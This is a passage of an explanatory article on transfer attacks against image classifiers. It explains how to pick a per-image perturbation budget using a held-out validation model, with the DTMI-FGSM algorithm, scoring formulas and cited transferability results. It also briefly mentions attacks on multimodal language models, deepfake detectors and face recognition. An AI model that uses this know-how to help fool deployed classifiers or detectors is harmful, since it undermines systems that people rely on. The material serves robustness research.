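# Choosing the perturbation budget of a transfer attack with a validation model

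## Transfer attacks and the size of the perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Much of the research concerns image classifiers. For example, a person still sees a koala in the altered photograph, but the classifier labels it as something else. People who measure the robustness of classifiers make such images because the share that fools a model, and the size of the change needed, indicate how easily the model breaks.

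A transfer attack targets an image classifier that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker alters an image until it fools models they have, hoping it also fools the hidden one. They must also choose how large to make the alteration, because the hidden classifier still answers correctly if it is too small, and the picture looks damaged if it is too large.

### Probabilities and norms

An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class from an image's pixel values. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox become probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, so an attack succeeds once a wrong class has a higher probability than the true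 one. ImageNet, the photo collection used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes, so the true class can have the highest probability even when that probability is well below one half.

Researchers measure the size of an alteration with a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into a single number. If four grey pixels with values 100, 120, 140 and 160, on a scale of 0 to 255, become 103, 120, 136 and 160, the changes are +3, 0, −4 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change, here 4. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, here √(9 + 16) = 5. If all four pixels had changed by 4, the ℓ∞ norm would still be 4, but the ℓ2 norm would be 8. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm therefore restricts how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. That limit is the perturbation budget, also called the radius and written ε.

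### Access and transfer

An attacker with white-box access has the full model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would alter the model's output. An attacker with any less access has black-box access. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) groups black-box attacks by whether the attacker can see the hidden model's scores, only its final label, or nothing at all. Transfer attacks belong to the last group. The hidden classifier is called the target model, and the models the attacker has in full are called the source models.

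Transfer attacks work because models trained for the same task share some weaknesses, though some pairs of models share more than others. Liu and Wang built adversarial images from 5,000 ImageNet photographs on one source model, ResNet-50, using a basic attack with a radius of 16. Of these images, 94.9% fooled ResNet-50. Only 45.9% fooled DenseNet-121 and 34.5% fooled Inception-v3, both convolutional networks like the source, and 10.5% fooled ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different architecture. Running the attack for 300 steps instead of 10 reduced success on Inception-v3 to 30.4%, because the perturbation had become too closely fitted to the source model.

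Attacking the average of several source models tends to transfer better than attacking one. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, instead divide the source models into training models and a validation model. They build the perturbation from the training models' gradients and use the validation model only to determine when the perturbation is large enough.

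### Two kinds of attack

A fixed-budget attack maximises the model's loss (a number that grows as the probability of the true class falls) over all images within a preset distance ε of the original. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are well-known minimum-norm attacks.

Both problems make sense with white-box access because the attacker can check at any time whether the model has failed. A transfer attacker cannot check this on the target, and nearly all transfer attacks use a fixed budget.

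Liu and colleagues build on a strong transfer attack called DTMI-FGSM. FGSM, the "fast gradient sign method", computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. The other letters stand for diverse inputs (D), translation invariance (T), momentum (M) and iteration (I), which earlier researchers added to help the attack transfer.

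1. With probability 0.7, resize the current image at random by up to about 10% and pad it.
2. Feed it to the training models and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Smooth the gradient by blurring it with a 5-by-5 Gaussian kernel.
4. Rescale the result and add it to the running total from earlier steps. This running total is the momentum.
5. Move each pixel value one step up or down, following the sign of the total.
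6. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from where it started.

In symbols:

$$m_{t+1} = \gamma\, m_t + \frac{W * \nabla_{x_t} L\big(f(T(x_t,p)),\,y\big)}{\big\lVert W * \nabla_{x_t} L\big(f(T(x_t,p)),\,y\big)\big\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, *y* its true class, *f* the training models and *L* the loss. *T* is the random resizing, applied with probability *p*, and *W* is the blurring kernel. The momentum *m* starts at zero, and γ is the fraction of it carried over at each step (γ = 1 in these experiments). The step size is α, and Π is the projection back into the allowed radius.

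Liu and colleagues take ten steps at a given radius, each an eighth of that radius. With ε = 16, each step is 2, so a pixel value that starts at 100 and increases at every step reaches 116 after eight steps. A ninth step would take it to 118, but the projection returns it to 116.

Each addition keeps the perturbation from depending too closely on the models that produced it. Momentum steadies the direction from step to step, resizing stops the attack from relying on the exact pixel grid, and the blur has roughly the effect of attacking many slightly shifted copies of the image. In Liu and Wang's tests, resizing helped much more than the blur. Momentum alone gave 34.5% on Inception-v3 and 10.5% on ViT. Adding random resizing raised these figures to 52.4% and 23.9%, while adding the blur instead raised them only to 35.0% and 12.7%.

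### How researchers set the budget

Researchers usually pick one radius and apply it to every image in the test set. For years the standard ℓ∞ radius was 16/255, meaning 16 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* that the field has since moved rapidly to 8/255 and even 4/255. But only part of the field has moved. Liu and Wang still describe 16/255 as a common setting, and Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) use it for all their main comparisons in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*.

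Few papers explain their choice of perturbation budget. Zheng and colleagues do, and their main reason is that attacks now succeed too easily at 16/255 for good ones to be told apart. Their results support this. At 16/255, six of the nineteen rival attacks they tested fooled the network DenseNet-201 more than 98% of the time. At 4/255, the rivals' average success rates against ten ordinary convolutional networks ranged from 40.4% to 82.9%, a wide enough spread to compare them.

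They also ran a detector of adversarial images and measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. The average over ten attacks was 0.862 at 4/255, 0.942 at 8/255 and 0.945 at 16/255. So for an attacker who wants to avoid detection, most of the added risk comes from raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255.

Even so, Zheng and colleagues keep 16/255 for targeted attacks, which must make the model give one particular wrong answer and are much harder than attacks that accept any wrong answer. At that radius, a plain iterated attack had an average success rate of 1.8% across 31 target models, and their method had 43.5%.

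*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark, defends its budget differently. It allows 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and 5 under the ℓ2 norm so that the changes are "almost imperceptible". The two limits are not equivalent. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12. An ℓ2 budget of 5, spread evenly over the same image, moves each value by only about 3.3 levels out of 255. The size of a budget is therefore hard to judge without knowing the norm and the pixel scale.

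These are reasonable grounds for choosing a benchmark setting, but they concern the test set as a whole or how competing methods compare, not how much a particular photograph needs to change.

### What a larger radius buys and costs

In most experiments, attacks transfer much better with a larger radius. As part of work on fooling deepfake detectors, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization and Transferability Enhancement*, ran a conventional attack on a ResNet-50 and tested the images on a DenseNet-121. They also recorded the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 when two images are identical and falls as they diverge. Yuan and colleagues varied the radius of a targeted attack on multimodal language models, which take images as well as text.

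| Radius | Pei and colleagues: transfer success | Pei and colleagues: SSIM | Yuan and colleagues: average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 5.23% | 0.8627 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 15.35% | 0.7876 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 43.38% | 0.6032 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | not tested | not tested | 80.0% |

Both success columns rise steeply, but they come from different tasks and should not be compared with each other. In the first, raising the radius from 8 to 16 nearly triples the success rate and greatly reduces the similarity. The radius can matter as much as the method. Liu and Wang tested an improved attack at radii from 4 to 14 and found that at 8, 10 and 12 it did better than the basic attack at a radius 2 levels larger. Someone comparing two attacks at different radii could easily credit the method with an improvement that came from the radius.

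This pattern does not always hold. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, found that changing the radius between 2/255 and 32/255 had almost no effect on black-box success, which stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for vision transformers. Because success was already high at 2/255, the smallest radius tested, the most likely explanation is that this radius was more than most of the images needed. Alternatively, the attack may have made poor use of the larger radii, since even its white-box success on the convolutional networks stayed near 94%. If the first explanation is right, using 16/255 on such models would add visible noise without making the attack more successful.

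The radius alone does not determine how visible the noise is. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* by Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), the contest's runner-up team said that changes of 16 levels per pixel may still spoil an image for a human viewer. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) cites a benchmark of 23 transfer attacks, all at 16/255, in which many of the strong attacks were easier to see than a plain baseline attack with the same radius.

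A suitable budget also depends on the image. *VIP* (2025), which describes an attack on vision-language models, reports better image quality with no fixed budget than with a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale (51 levels). It attributes this to texture, because noise is easier to see in a uniform region than in a busy one. The radius at which the attack succeeds against the target also varies between images, as Liu and colleagues illustrate by attacking several photographs at a series of radii.

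### One score for both aims

To judge an attack on success and size together, Liu and colleagues use a total score. Each image that fools the target earns a reward that shrinks as the change grows, each image that fails earns zero, and the total score is the average over all *N* images:

$$S_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{image } i \text{ fools the target}\}\cdot R(\varepsilon_i) = \frac{N_0}{N}\times S_{\text{APR}}$$

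*N*₀ is the number of images that fool the target, so *N*₀/*N* is the transfer success rate. The average perturbation reward, *S*_APR, is the mean reward over only the images that succeed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the reward is *R*(ε) = 1/ε, where ε is measured in levels out of 255.

Take three invented images. The first fools the target at any radius from 4 up, the second at any radius from 16 up, and the third at no radius the attacker is willing to use. Suppose the attacker gives them radii of 4, 16 and 8. The rewards are 1/4, 1/16 and 0. The transfer success rate is 2/3, the average perturbation reward is (0.25 + 0.0625)/2 ≈ 0.156, and the total score is their product, about 0.104. A single radius for all three does worse:

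| Radii used | Transfer success rate | Average perturbation reward | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for every image | 1/3 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 16 for every image | 2/3 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 4, 16 and 8 | 2/3 | 0.156 | 0.104 |

A reward of 1/ε favours small changes so strongly that radius 4 scores higher here than radius 16, even though it fools half as many images. A reward that falls more slowly with ε could reverse that order. The penalty for a failure is the same whether the attacker barely changed the image or covered it in noise. The reward depends only on the radius, so it does not account for texture.

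Still, the last row of the table beats a fixed radius of 16 under any reward that decreases with perturbation size, because it fools the same images with less change. Choosing those radii required knowing that 4 was enough for the first image and that the second needed 16. An attacker who could query the target would try the radii in increasing order and stop at the first that worked. An attacker who can't query the target needs another way to choose the radius for each image.

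## Why the smallest perturbation that fools a hidden classifier is hard to find

Liu and colleagues write the attacker's problem for a single image as a minimisation with one constraint:

$$\min_{x'}\; D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat g(x') \neq y$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its true class and *x′* the altered image. *D* is the distance between the two images, for example under the ℓ∞ norm, and ĝ(*x′*) is the label the target model *g* gives the altered image. The attacker can compute the distance exactly, but the constraint depends on a model the attacker cannot see, which is partly why Liu and colleagues call the problem intractable.

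### What the attacker lacks

An attacker with white-box access can use the target's gradients to decide how to change the image, and can run the target on each candidate image to check whether the constraint holds. An attacker who can only send queries loses the gradients but can still check each candidate. A pure transfer attacker can do neither. Under the strict definition of this setting in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker has the source models' architectures, weights and gradients, but sends the target no queries while building the adversarial example.

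An attacker who can't get the hidden classifier's gradients can use those of source models instead, and refinements like those in DTMI-FGSM make them a better substitute. The attacker also can't check whether a perturbation fools the hidden classifier, and this problem has had less attention. Liu and colleagues believe they were the first to explore transfer attacks that adapt the perturbation budget to each image.

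Even full access to the classifier would not give the exact minimum. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the white-box problem has no closed-form solution, so minimum-norm attacks search for the minimum step by step. The distance between the original and any misclassified image they find is an upper bound on the true minimum, but a better search might find a closer image. Different attacks, and even different settings of the same attack, can return different distances for the same image.

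### Two meanings of "smallest"

People use "the smallest perturbation that fools the target" for two quantities. The minimum distance, *d*\*(*x*), is the size of the smallest change of any kind that makes the target misclassify *x*. The required radius, *r*(*x*), is the smallest radius at which a particular attack on the training models produces an image that fools the target. The minimum distance depends only on the target and the image, while the required radius also depends on the attack.

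$$d^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : \hat g(x+\delta) \neq y\}, \qquad r(x) = \min\{\varepsilon : \hat g(A(x,\varepsilon)) \neq y\}$$

*A*(*x*, ε) is the image that the attack returns at radius ε. This image always lies within ε of the original, so the required radius is at least the minimum distance, but it can be much larger.

Liu and colleagues state their problem in terms of the minimum distance. To solve it approximately, they run a fixed-budget attack at each radius on a finite list. At best, this finds the required radius, rounded up to the next radius on the list. The required radius can be larger than the minimum distance, which matters when measuring robustness. If a transfer attack needs a radius of 12 to fool the target on some image, the target's minimum distance for that image is at most 12, and it may be 3.

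### A linear example

A target with a flat boundary shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the target has only two classes, and the original image lies 1.2 from the boundary between them under the ℓ2 norm. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle. The attack takes its direction from the training models instead, and this direction makes an angle θ with the shortest path, where cos θ = 0.3. Each unit of travel then brings the image only 0.3 units closer to the boundary, so the attack must travel

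$$r = \frac{d^*}{\cos\theta} = \frac{1.2}{0.3} = 4.0$$

An attacker who somehow knew exactly when the target would fail would choose a radius of 4.0, and would still be changing the image 3.3 times as much as necessary. No choice of radius recovers that factor. Only a better direction does:

| Cosine of the angle | Required radius | Multiple of the minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
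| 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 0 or less | none works | – |

A cosine of 0.3 is far better than chance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a random direction in that many dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 in absolute value. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary. When an attack reaches a cosine of 0.3, the training models have therefore provided a lot of information about the target.

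The same loss occurs under the ℓ∞ norm, where an attack like FGSM moves every value by the same amount and chooses only the signs. In a linear model, each value has a weight in the target's score. Suppose the attack gets the sign right for values that carry 65% of the total weight and wrong for the other 35%. The wrong moves cancel part of the right ones, leaving 65 − 35 = 30% of the effect of a perfect attack, so the required radius is again 3.3 times the minimum distance.

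### Why the source model's own minimum does not help

A minimum-norm attack on a source model can find a change that is too small to fool the target. Suppose that in the linear example the source model's boundary lies 1.0 away along the attack's direction. The attack stops just past that boundary, when the image has moved only 0.3 towards the target's boundary, a quarter of the distance needed.

In *HORNET*, which proposes a method that queries the target, Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025) tested how well minimum-norm attacks transfer between models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ran six such attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, on an undefended source model under the ℓ∞ norm. All six fooled the source on 100% of the images, but their success rates on four other models ranged from 0% to 5.6%.

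That comparison is harsh on minimum-norm attacks, because all four targets had defences against adversarial examples and the source had none. No attack got above 0.1% against a target trained on adversarial examples, but even an attacker with full access would probably need larger changes to fool such a model. The figures therefore reflect both the weakness of minimum-norm attacks and the strength of the targets.

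Undefended targets are a fairer test. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) built adversarial examples very close to the source model's boundary. They tried these on 100 models that had the same architecture and training data as the source and differed only in their random initial weights. On average, an example fooled 8% of the models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 36% on CIFAR-10. So examples near the source's boundary do sometimes transfer, but most attempts fail even against models this similar to the source.

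A fixed-budget attack does better because it keeps going after it has fooled the source model. The source model alone is not enough to determine how much further the attack must go to fool the hidden classifier.

### Why images need different radii

In the linear example, the required radius is a distance divided by a cosine, and both can vary between images. If the target scores "leopard" only slightly above "jaguar", the boundary is probably close. The direction computed from the training models may also point almost straight at the target's boundary for one photograph and run nearly parallel to it for another.

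In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) measured the variation on 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven models all classified correctly. They ran an iterated attack with momentum, using 50 steps and a maximum radius of 38 levels. After each step they tested the image on the other models and kept the smallest perturbation that transferred.

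They also computed, for each unaltered photograph, the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest. The table compares the tenth of the photographs with the lowest ratios (the clear cases) to the tenth with the highest (the close calls). For each group, it gives the average ℓ∞ change among examples that transferred, converted to levels out of 255.

| Source and target | Clear cases | Close calls |
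|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 23 | 5 |
| ViT-L to AlexNet | 26 | 8 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 23 | 13 |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 18 | 10 |

Across the seven pairs that Ozbulak and colleagues list, the clear cases needed roughly 1.8 to 4.5 times as much change as the close calls. The true spread is probably wider, since these averages leave out images that never transferred within the maximum radius. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, 47% of the clear cases and 18% of the close calls never transferred. A single radius of 16 would give many of the close calls more noise than they need and still fail on many of the clear cases.

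That ratio could give an attacker a sensible first guess at the radius, but it is too imprecise to determine it. Computing the ratio takes one pass through a source model and no attack. Its correlation with the ℓ∞ change was −0.54 for the momentum attack, which is in the expected direction, but a straight-line prediction with this correlation explains only about 29% of the variation between images.

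### Why a larger radius can fail where a smaller one worked

The search is also harder than it looks in the linear example. In that example, the attack moves in a straight line and crosses the boundary once, so every radius above the required one works. Real attacks and boundaries are less regular, so a radius above the smallest one that works may still fail.

A run at radius 12 starts afresh instead of continuing the perturbation from radius 8. In DTMI-FGSM the step size is an eighth of the radius, so the two runs diverge at the first step and end at different images. The boundary between classes also bends. Katzir and Elovici argue that training data are too sparse to determine it everywhere in such a high-dimensional space, which leaves "cavities" whose shape depends on the network's random initial weights. The image at radius 8 may land in a cavity where the target model misclassifies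 it, while the image at radius 12 may land beyond the cavity and be classified correctly again.

A larger radius also gives the attack more room to exploit weaknesses that only the training models have. There is some indirect evidence for this. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared several attacks on versions of the Inception network at a radius of 16 and found that examples from one-step FGSM transferred most often and those from an iterated attack least often. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2022), Levy, Amit and colleagues also saw one-step examples transfer well, and suggested that an attack with many small steps may rely on minor features that the target does not share. Both comparisons hold the radius fixed, so they don't show that the explanation applies when the radius grows.

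Average results hide such reversals. Suppose that raising the radius from 8 to 12 makes the attack succeed on 15 out of 100 images where it had failed, and fail on 5 where it had succeeded. The transfer success rate still rises by ten points. An attacker who learns that radius 12 failed on an image therefore can't conclude that radius 8 would have failed too, and a rule that stops at a certain radius can go wrong for the same reason.

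### Predicting whether one example will transfer

Katzir and Elovici tested how far an attacker can tell, by looking at a finished example, whether it would fool the target, and concluded that in practice the attacker can't. If the attacker could, the difficulties above wouldn't matter much.

Katzir and Elovici's MNIST experiment used 1,000 images with 100 perturbations each. For each of the 100,000 examples, they recorded the share of the 100 target models that it fooled. The standard deviation of this share averaged 0.02 among perturbations of the same image and was 0.18 across all the examples. A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 gave 0.19 and 0.45, respectively. The choice of image therefore mattered a good deal more than the choice of perturbation. Katzir and Elovici take this as a sign that transfer is local, so one has to assess it example by example. But it also gives an attacker something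 stable to predict, because some images transfer to many models, and an attacker who holds several models could find out which.

Katzir and Elovici next made two sets of CIFAR-10 examples with identical attack settings, one on each of two source models that differed only in their initial random weights. In 80% of cases, the matching examples from the two sets either both fooled a given target or both failed. Agreement dropped to 27% when they removed the many examples that never fooled anything, partly because this removed only cases where the two sets agreed. Still, the experiment shows that the source model's initial weights strongly affect which examples transfer. It does not test whether a third model's output on an example predicts the target's output on the same example, which a validation model would have to do.

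Their last experiment comes closer to that. They took the MNIST examples, which they had built on a neural network, and tried them on 100 random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees). The forests were much easier to fool than the networks, and an example fooled 74% of them on average. Across examples, the correlation between the share of networks fooled and the share of forests fooled was only 0.24, so a set of neural networks is a poor guide to whether an example will fool a random forest. This is a hard case, though, since a hidden image classifier is far more likely to be another neural network.

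How accurate a prediction must be also depends on its use. Katzir and Elovici consider a traveller trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom an 80% chance of success is unacceptable. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) still cites their work as showing that reliable prediction is nearly impossible. Someone measuring robustness over a thousand images has less at stake in each one, and would find 80% accuracy very useful.

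Levy and colleagues, who include Elovici, ask the more modest question of which examples are most likely to transfer. They treat the target as a random draw from all the models it might plausibly be, and define an example's expected transferability as the chance that it fools such a model. To estimate this, they build the example on one source model and run it through a set *F*₀ of other source models:

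$$S(x') = \frac{1}{|F_0|}\sum_{j \in F_0}\big(1 - p_j(y \mid x')\big)$$

Here *p*ⱼ(*y* | *x′*) is the probability that model *j* gives the true class. A score near 1 means that all the models in *F*₀ give the true class almost no probability. Levy and colleagues used this score instead of counting how many models the example fools, because with three models a count can take only four values and many examples would tie. They compared the two methods on a pair of ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images, at a radius of 1/255. The examples fooled the source network 98% of the time and the other only about 20% of the time. The averaged probabilities were better than the count at identifying the examples that transferred.

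In the main tests, the source, the target and the three scoring models had different architectures, apart from some vision transformers that differed only in size. These are the results on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, with a standard iterated attack, over 25 pairs of source and target:

| Examples used | Lowest success rate of any pair | Highest success rate of any pair |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 19.6% | 60.2% |
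| Top-scoring 20% | 74.8% | 98.4% |
| Top-scoring 5% | 93.4% | 100% |

That is strong evidence that other models can predict transfer, at least for the top-ranked examples. The source model alone was a much worse predictor. Levy and colleagues ranked images by the source model's confidence on the unaltered image, and by how much random noise changed that confidence. The rankings were useful for only 45 of 100 combinations of architectures, and then only for the single top-ranked example.

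Choosing a radius is closer to another of their tests, in which the attacker must use one particular image. For each of 100 images, they generated 27 perturbations with random starting points and varied settings, and kept the one with the highest score. They then ranked the 100 images as well. On ImageNet, the top 20 fooled the target between 65% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair, against averages of 19% to 60% without any selection. The second ranking again favours easy images, so these figures do not isolate the effect of choosing among 27 perturbations. That choice may well have contributed less than the choice of images, because perturbations of the same image differed little in Katzir and Elovici's MNIST experiment.

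Ranking is also of limited use when hardly any examples transfer. On a set of road-sign photographs, attacks between one pair of models succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. The top-scoring 5% of examples succeeded 15% of the time, and even a perfect ranking would have raised that to only 30%.

All the examples in each of these rankings had the same maximum radius, and the attacker could discard the ones that scored badly. Someone who sets a budget for every image can't discard any, because the hard images count too. But they can still use the score by increasing the radius for a single image in steps and tracking how far the held-out models' probability for the true class falls.

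## The stopping rule, step by step

In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2021) proposed a rule that does this and stops once that probability is low enough. Liu and colleagues kept the rule in a longer 2022 paper and applied it to more kinds of attack.

### The algorithm

The attacker first splits the source models into training models, *f*, and a validation model, *h*. If either group contains several networks, Liu and colleagues average them with equal weights. The attacker also picks a maximum radius ε, a number of radii *K*, a stopping threshold η and a fixed-budget attack *A*, such as DTMI-FGSM. The radii are *k*ε/*K* for *k* = 1, 2, …, *K*. By default, ε = 20 and *K* = 5, so the radii are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

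The attacker then handles each image separately:

1. Start with the unaltered image and the smallest radius.
2. Run the fixed-budget attack against the training models at this radius.
3. Feed the resulting image to the validation model and read off its probability for the true class.
4. If the probability is below η, return this image and stop.
5. Otherwise go to the next radius and run the attack again, starting from the image just produced.
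6. If the probability is still not below η after the last radius, return the last image anyway.

In symbols, with *x*₀ = *x*:

$$x_k = A\!\left(x,\; x_{k-1},\; f,\; \tfrac{k\varepsilon}{K}\right), \qquad \text{stop at the first } k \text{ with } \; p_h(y \mid x_k) < \eta$$

Here *p*ₕ(*y* | *x*ₖ) is the validation model's probability for the true class. Because of step 6, some of the attacker's final images may have failed the check at every radius.

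The attack needs both the original image *x*, which is the centre of the allowed range, and *x*ₖ₋₁, which is only the starting point. Suppose the run at radius 4 has moved a pixel value from 100 to 104. At radius 8, each step is an eighth of the radius, or 1 level, and the value may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. If it keeps rising, it reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. If the gradients now point towards a darker pixel, ten steps can undo the first run's change and bring the value down to 94.

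Liu and colleagues start each run from the previous solution to speed up convergence. This should also make successive images more alike than if each run started from the original image, so a larger radius should less often fail where a smaller one worked. Such failures are still possible because the attack changes direction between radii.

The validation model adds little computation, needing one forward pass per radius compared with the attack's ten gradient steps. Almost any fixed-budget attack can replace DTMI-FGSM. Liu and colleagues test the rule with four attacks under the ℓ∞ norm and two that alter an image's colours and textures.

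### One image by hand

For a hypothetical photograph and the default radii, the validation model's probability for the true class is 0.93 at radius 4, 0.41 at radius 8, 0.06 at radius 12 and 0.004 at radius 16.

| Radius | Probability for the true class | With η = 0.1 | With η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | continue | continue |
| 8 | 0.41 | continue | continue |
| 12 | 0.06 | stop | continue |
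| 16 | 0.004 | – | stop |
| 20 | not needed | – | – |

Whether 12 or 16 is the better place to stop depends on the target. Suppose that one possible target first misclassifies the image at radius 12 and another at radius 16, and that both keep misclassifying it at larger radii. With the reward of 1/ε that Liu and colleagues use, the outcomes are:

| Target | η = 0.1, radius 12 | η = 0.01, radius 16 |
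|---|---|---|
| First fails at 12 | success, reward 0.083 | success, reward 0.063 |
| First fails at 16 | failure, reward 0 | success, reward 0.063 |

With the higher threshold, the attack stops at 12, which is just enough to fool a target that fails at 12 but not one that fails at 16. The lower threshold lets it continue to 16, which fools both but changes the image by 4 levels more than the weaker target requires.

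The two mistakes have different costs. Going one radius too far loses a quarter of the reward, while stopping one radius too soon loses all of it. If the image at radius 16 is sure to fool the target and the one at radius 12 does so with probability *q*, then stopping at 12 has the higher expected reward only when

$$\frac{q}{12} > \frac{1}{16}, \qquad \text{that is, when } q > 0.75$$

So the attacker should be fairly confident before stopping, even under a reward that favours small changes as strongly as this one does.

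### Why a wrong label is not enough

A simpler rule would stop as soon as the validation model gives a wrong label. For this photograph, that could happen at radius 8, where the true class has a probability of 0.41. The other classes share the remaining 0.59, so the label is wrong if one of them has more than 0.41. The rule would then stop at a radius where neither target fails.

The target and the validation model have different boundaries. If both models were random draws from the same pool, then by symmetry the target would be as likely to need a larger radius than the validation model as a smaller one. An attacker who stopped exactly at the validation model's boundary would therefore fail about half the time. Liu and colleagues require the image to cross that boundary with some margin, which they describe as a way to keep the attack from overfitting the training models.

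The log odds against the true class, ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), measure this margin. They are zero when *p* is one half and grow as *p* falls. A threshold of 0.1 requires log odds of at least 2.2, and a threshold of 0.01 requires 4.6. For the invented photograph, the log odds at the four radii are −2.6, 0.4, 2.8 and 5.5. Interpolated linearly, they pass zero at a radius of about 7.5, reach 2.2 at about 11 and reach 4.6 at about 14.7. The image therefore meets the two thresholds roughly 3.5 and 7 levels past the point where the true class has even odds, and the rule then rounds up to the next radius on the list.

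This margin is measured in the validation model's confidence, not in pixel levels. Doubling all the scores of a two-class classifier doubles its log odds but leaves every label, and therefore its boundary, unchanged. At radius 12, the log odds would be 5.5 instead of 2.8, so with η = 0.01 the attacker would stop there instead of going on to 16. The same threshold can therefore mean a wide margin with one validation model and a narrow margin with another, which is one reason it needs tuning.

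Other work supports the idea that confident errors transfer better. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes it as widely accepted that attacks that maximize a model's confidence in a wrong answer transfer better than minimum-norm attacks but make larger changes. *TREND* (2020) reports the same trade-off for the Carlini-Wagner attack. At the attack's lowest confidence setting, its examples fitted one network closely and transferred poorly. A higher setting improved transfer but made the changes larger.

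Both of these concern confidence on the model the attacker used to build the example. The stopping rule uses confidence on a second model, which should be better evidence about the target, a third model. Liu and colleagues test this directly by varying η and find that the transfer success rate falls as η rises. Some of that fall occurs simply because a higher η stops the attack at smaller radii, where any attack transfers less well.

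### The comparison with model selection

Liu and colleagues present their rule as a form of model selection, which in statistics means choosing between versions of a model that differ in some setting. For example, an analyst might fit a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic to part of a dataset. The cubic always fits that part at least as well as the others, but it may do so by fitting noise. The analyst therefore compares the curves on data not used for fitting.

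In a transfer attack, models take the place of data:

| Statistics | Transfer attack |
|---|---|
| Data for fitting | Training models |
| Fitted curve | Perturbation |
| Degree of the curve | Radius |
| Held-out data | Validation model |
| New data | Target model |

The attacker can't use the training models for the check, for the same reason that the cubic can't be judged on the points used to fit it. The attack directly lowers these models' probability for the true class, so they usually assign high probability to a wrong class even at a small radius. Liu and colleagues point out that if *f* and *h* were the same, the rule would stop too early and give every image a small perturbation.

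The rule, however, picks the smallest radius that is good enough, whereas ordinary model selection picks the setting with the lowest error on the held-out data. An attacker who minimized the validation model's probability for the true class would usually end up at the largest radius, because that probability tends to keep falling as the perturbation grows. The rule is closer to choosing the simplest curve whose held-out error is below some tolerance, and the data don't determine what that tolerance should be.

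After choosing the degree, analysts often refit the curve to all the data, including the part they had held out. The stopping rule omits the equivalent step, which would be to attack all the source models together, including the validation model, at the chosen radius. Liu and colleagues instead return the image they built on the training models alone, which is the same image the validation model checked. Refitting would probably improve transfer, but it would leave the attacker with no unused model to check the new image on.

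### Where the comparison breaks down

The attacker holds out only a handful of models, far fewer than the thousands of data points an analyst may hold out. Liu and colleagues use three networks as the validation model in their main controlled experiment, and Chen and colleagues report that their competition entry used eight. If a perturbation fools only half of the models that the target might plausibly be, it would still fool all three independently drawn validation networks one time in eight.

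If the attacker could draw the validation networks at random from the same population as the target, even three would give a useful guarantee. Suppose that the rule stops only when all *m* validation networks are wrong, and that a network which has failed at one radius keeps failing at larger ones. The attack then stops too soon only if the target needs a larger radius than every validation network. Among *m* + 1 networks drawn at random, the chance that the target is the hardest to fool is

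$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

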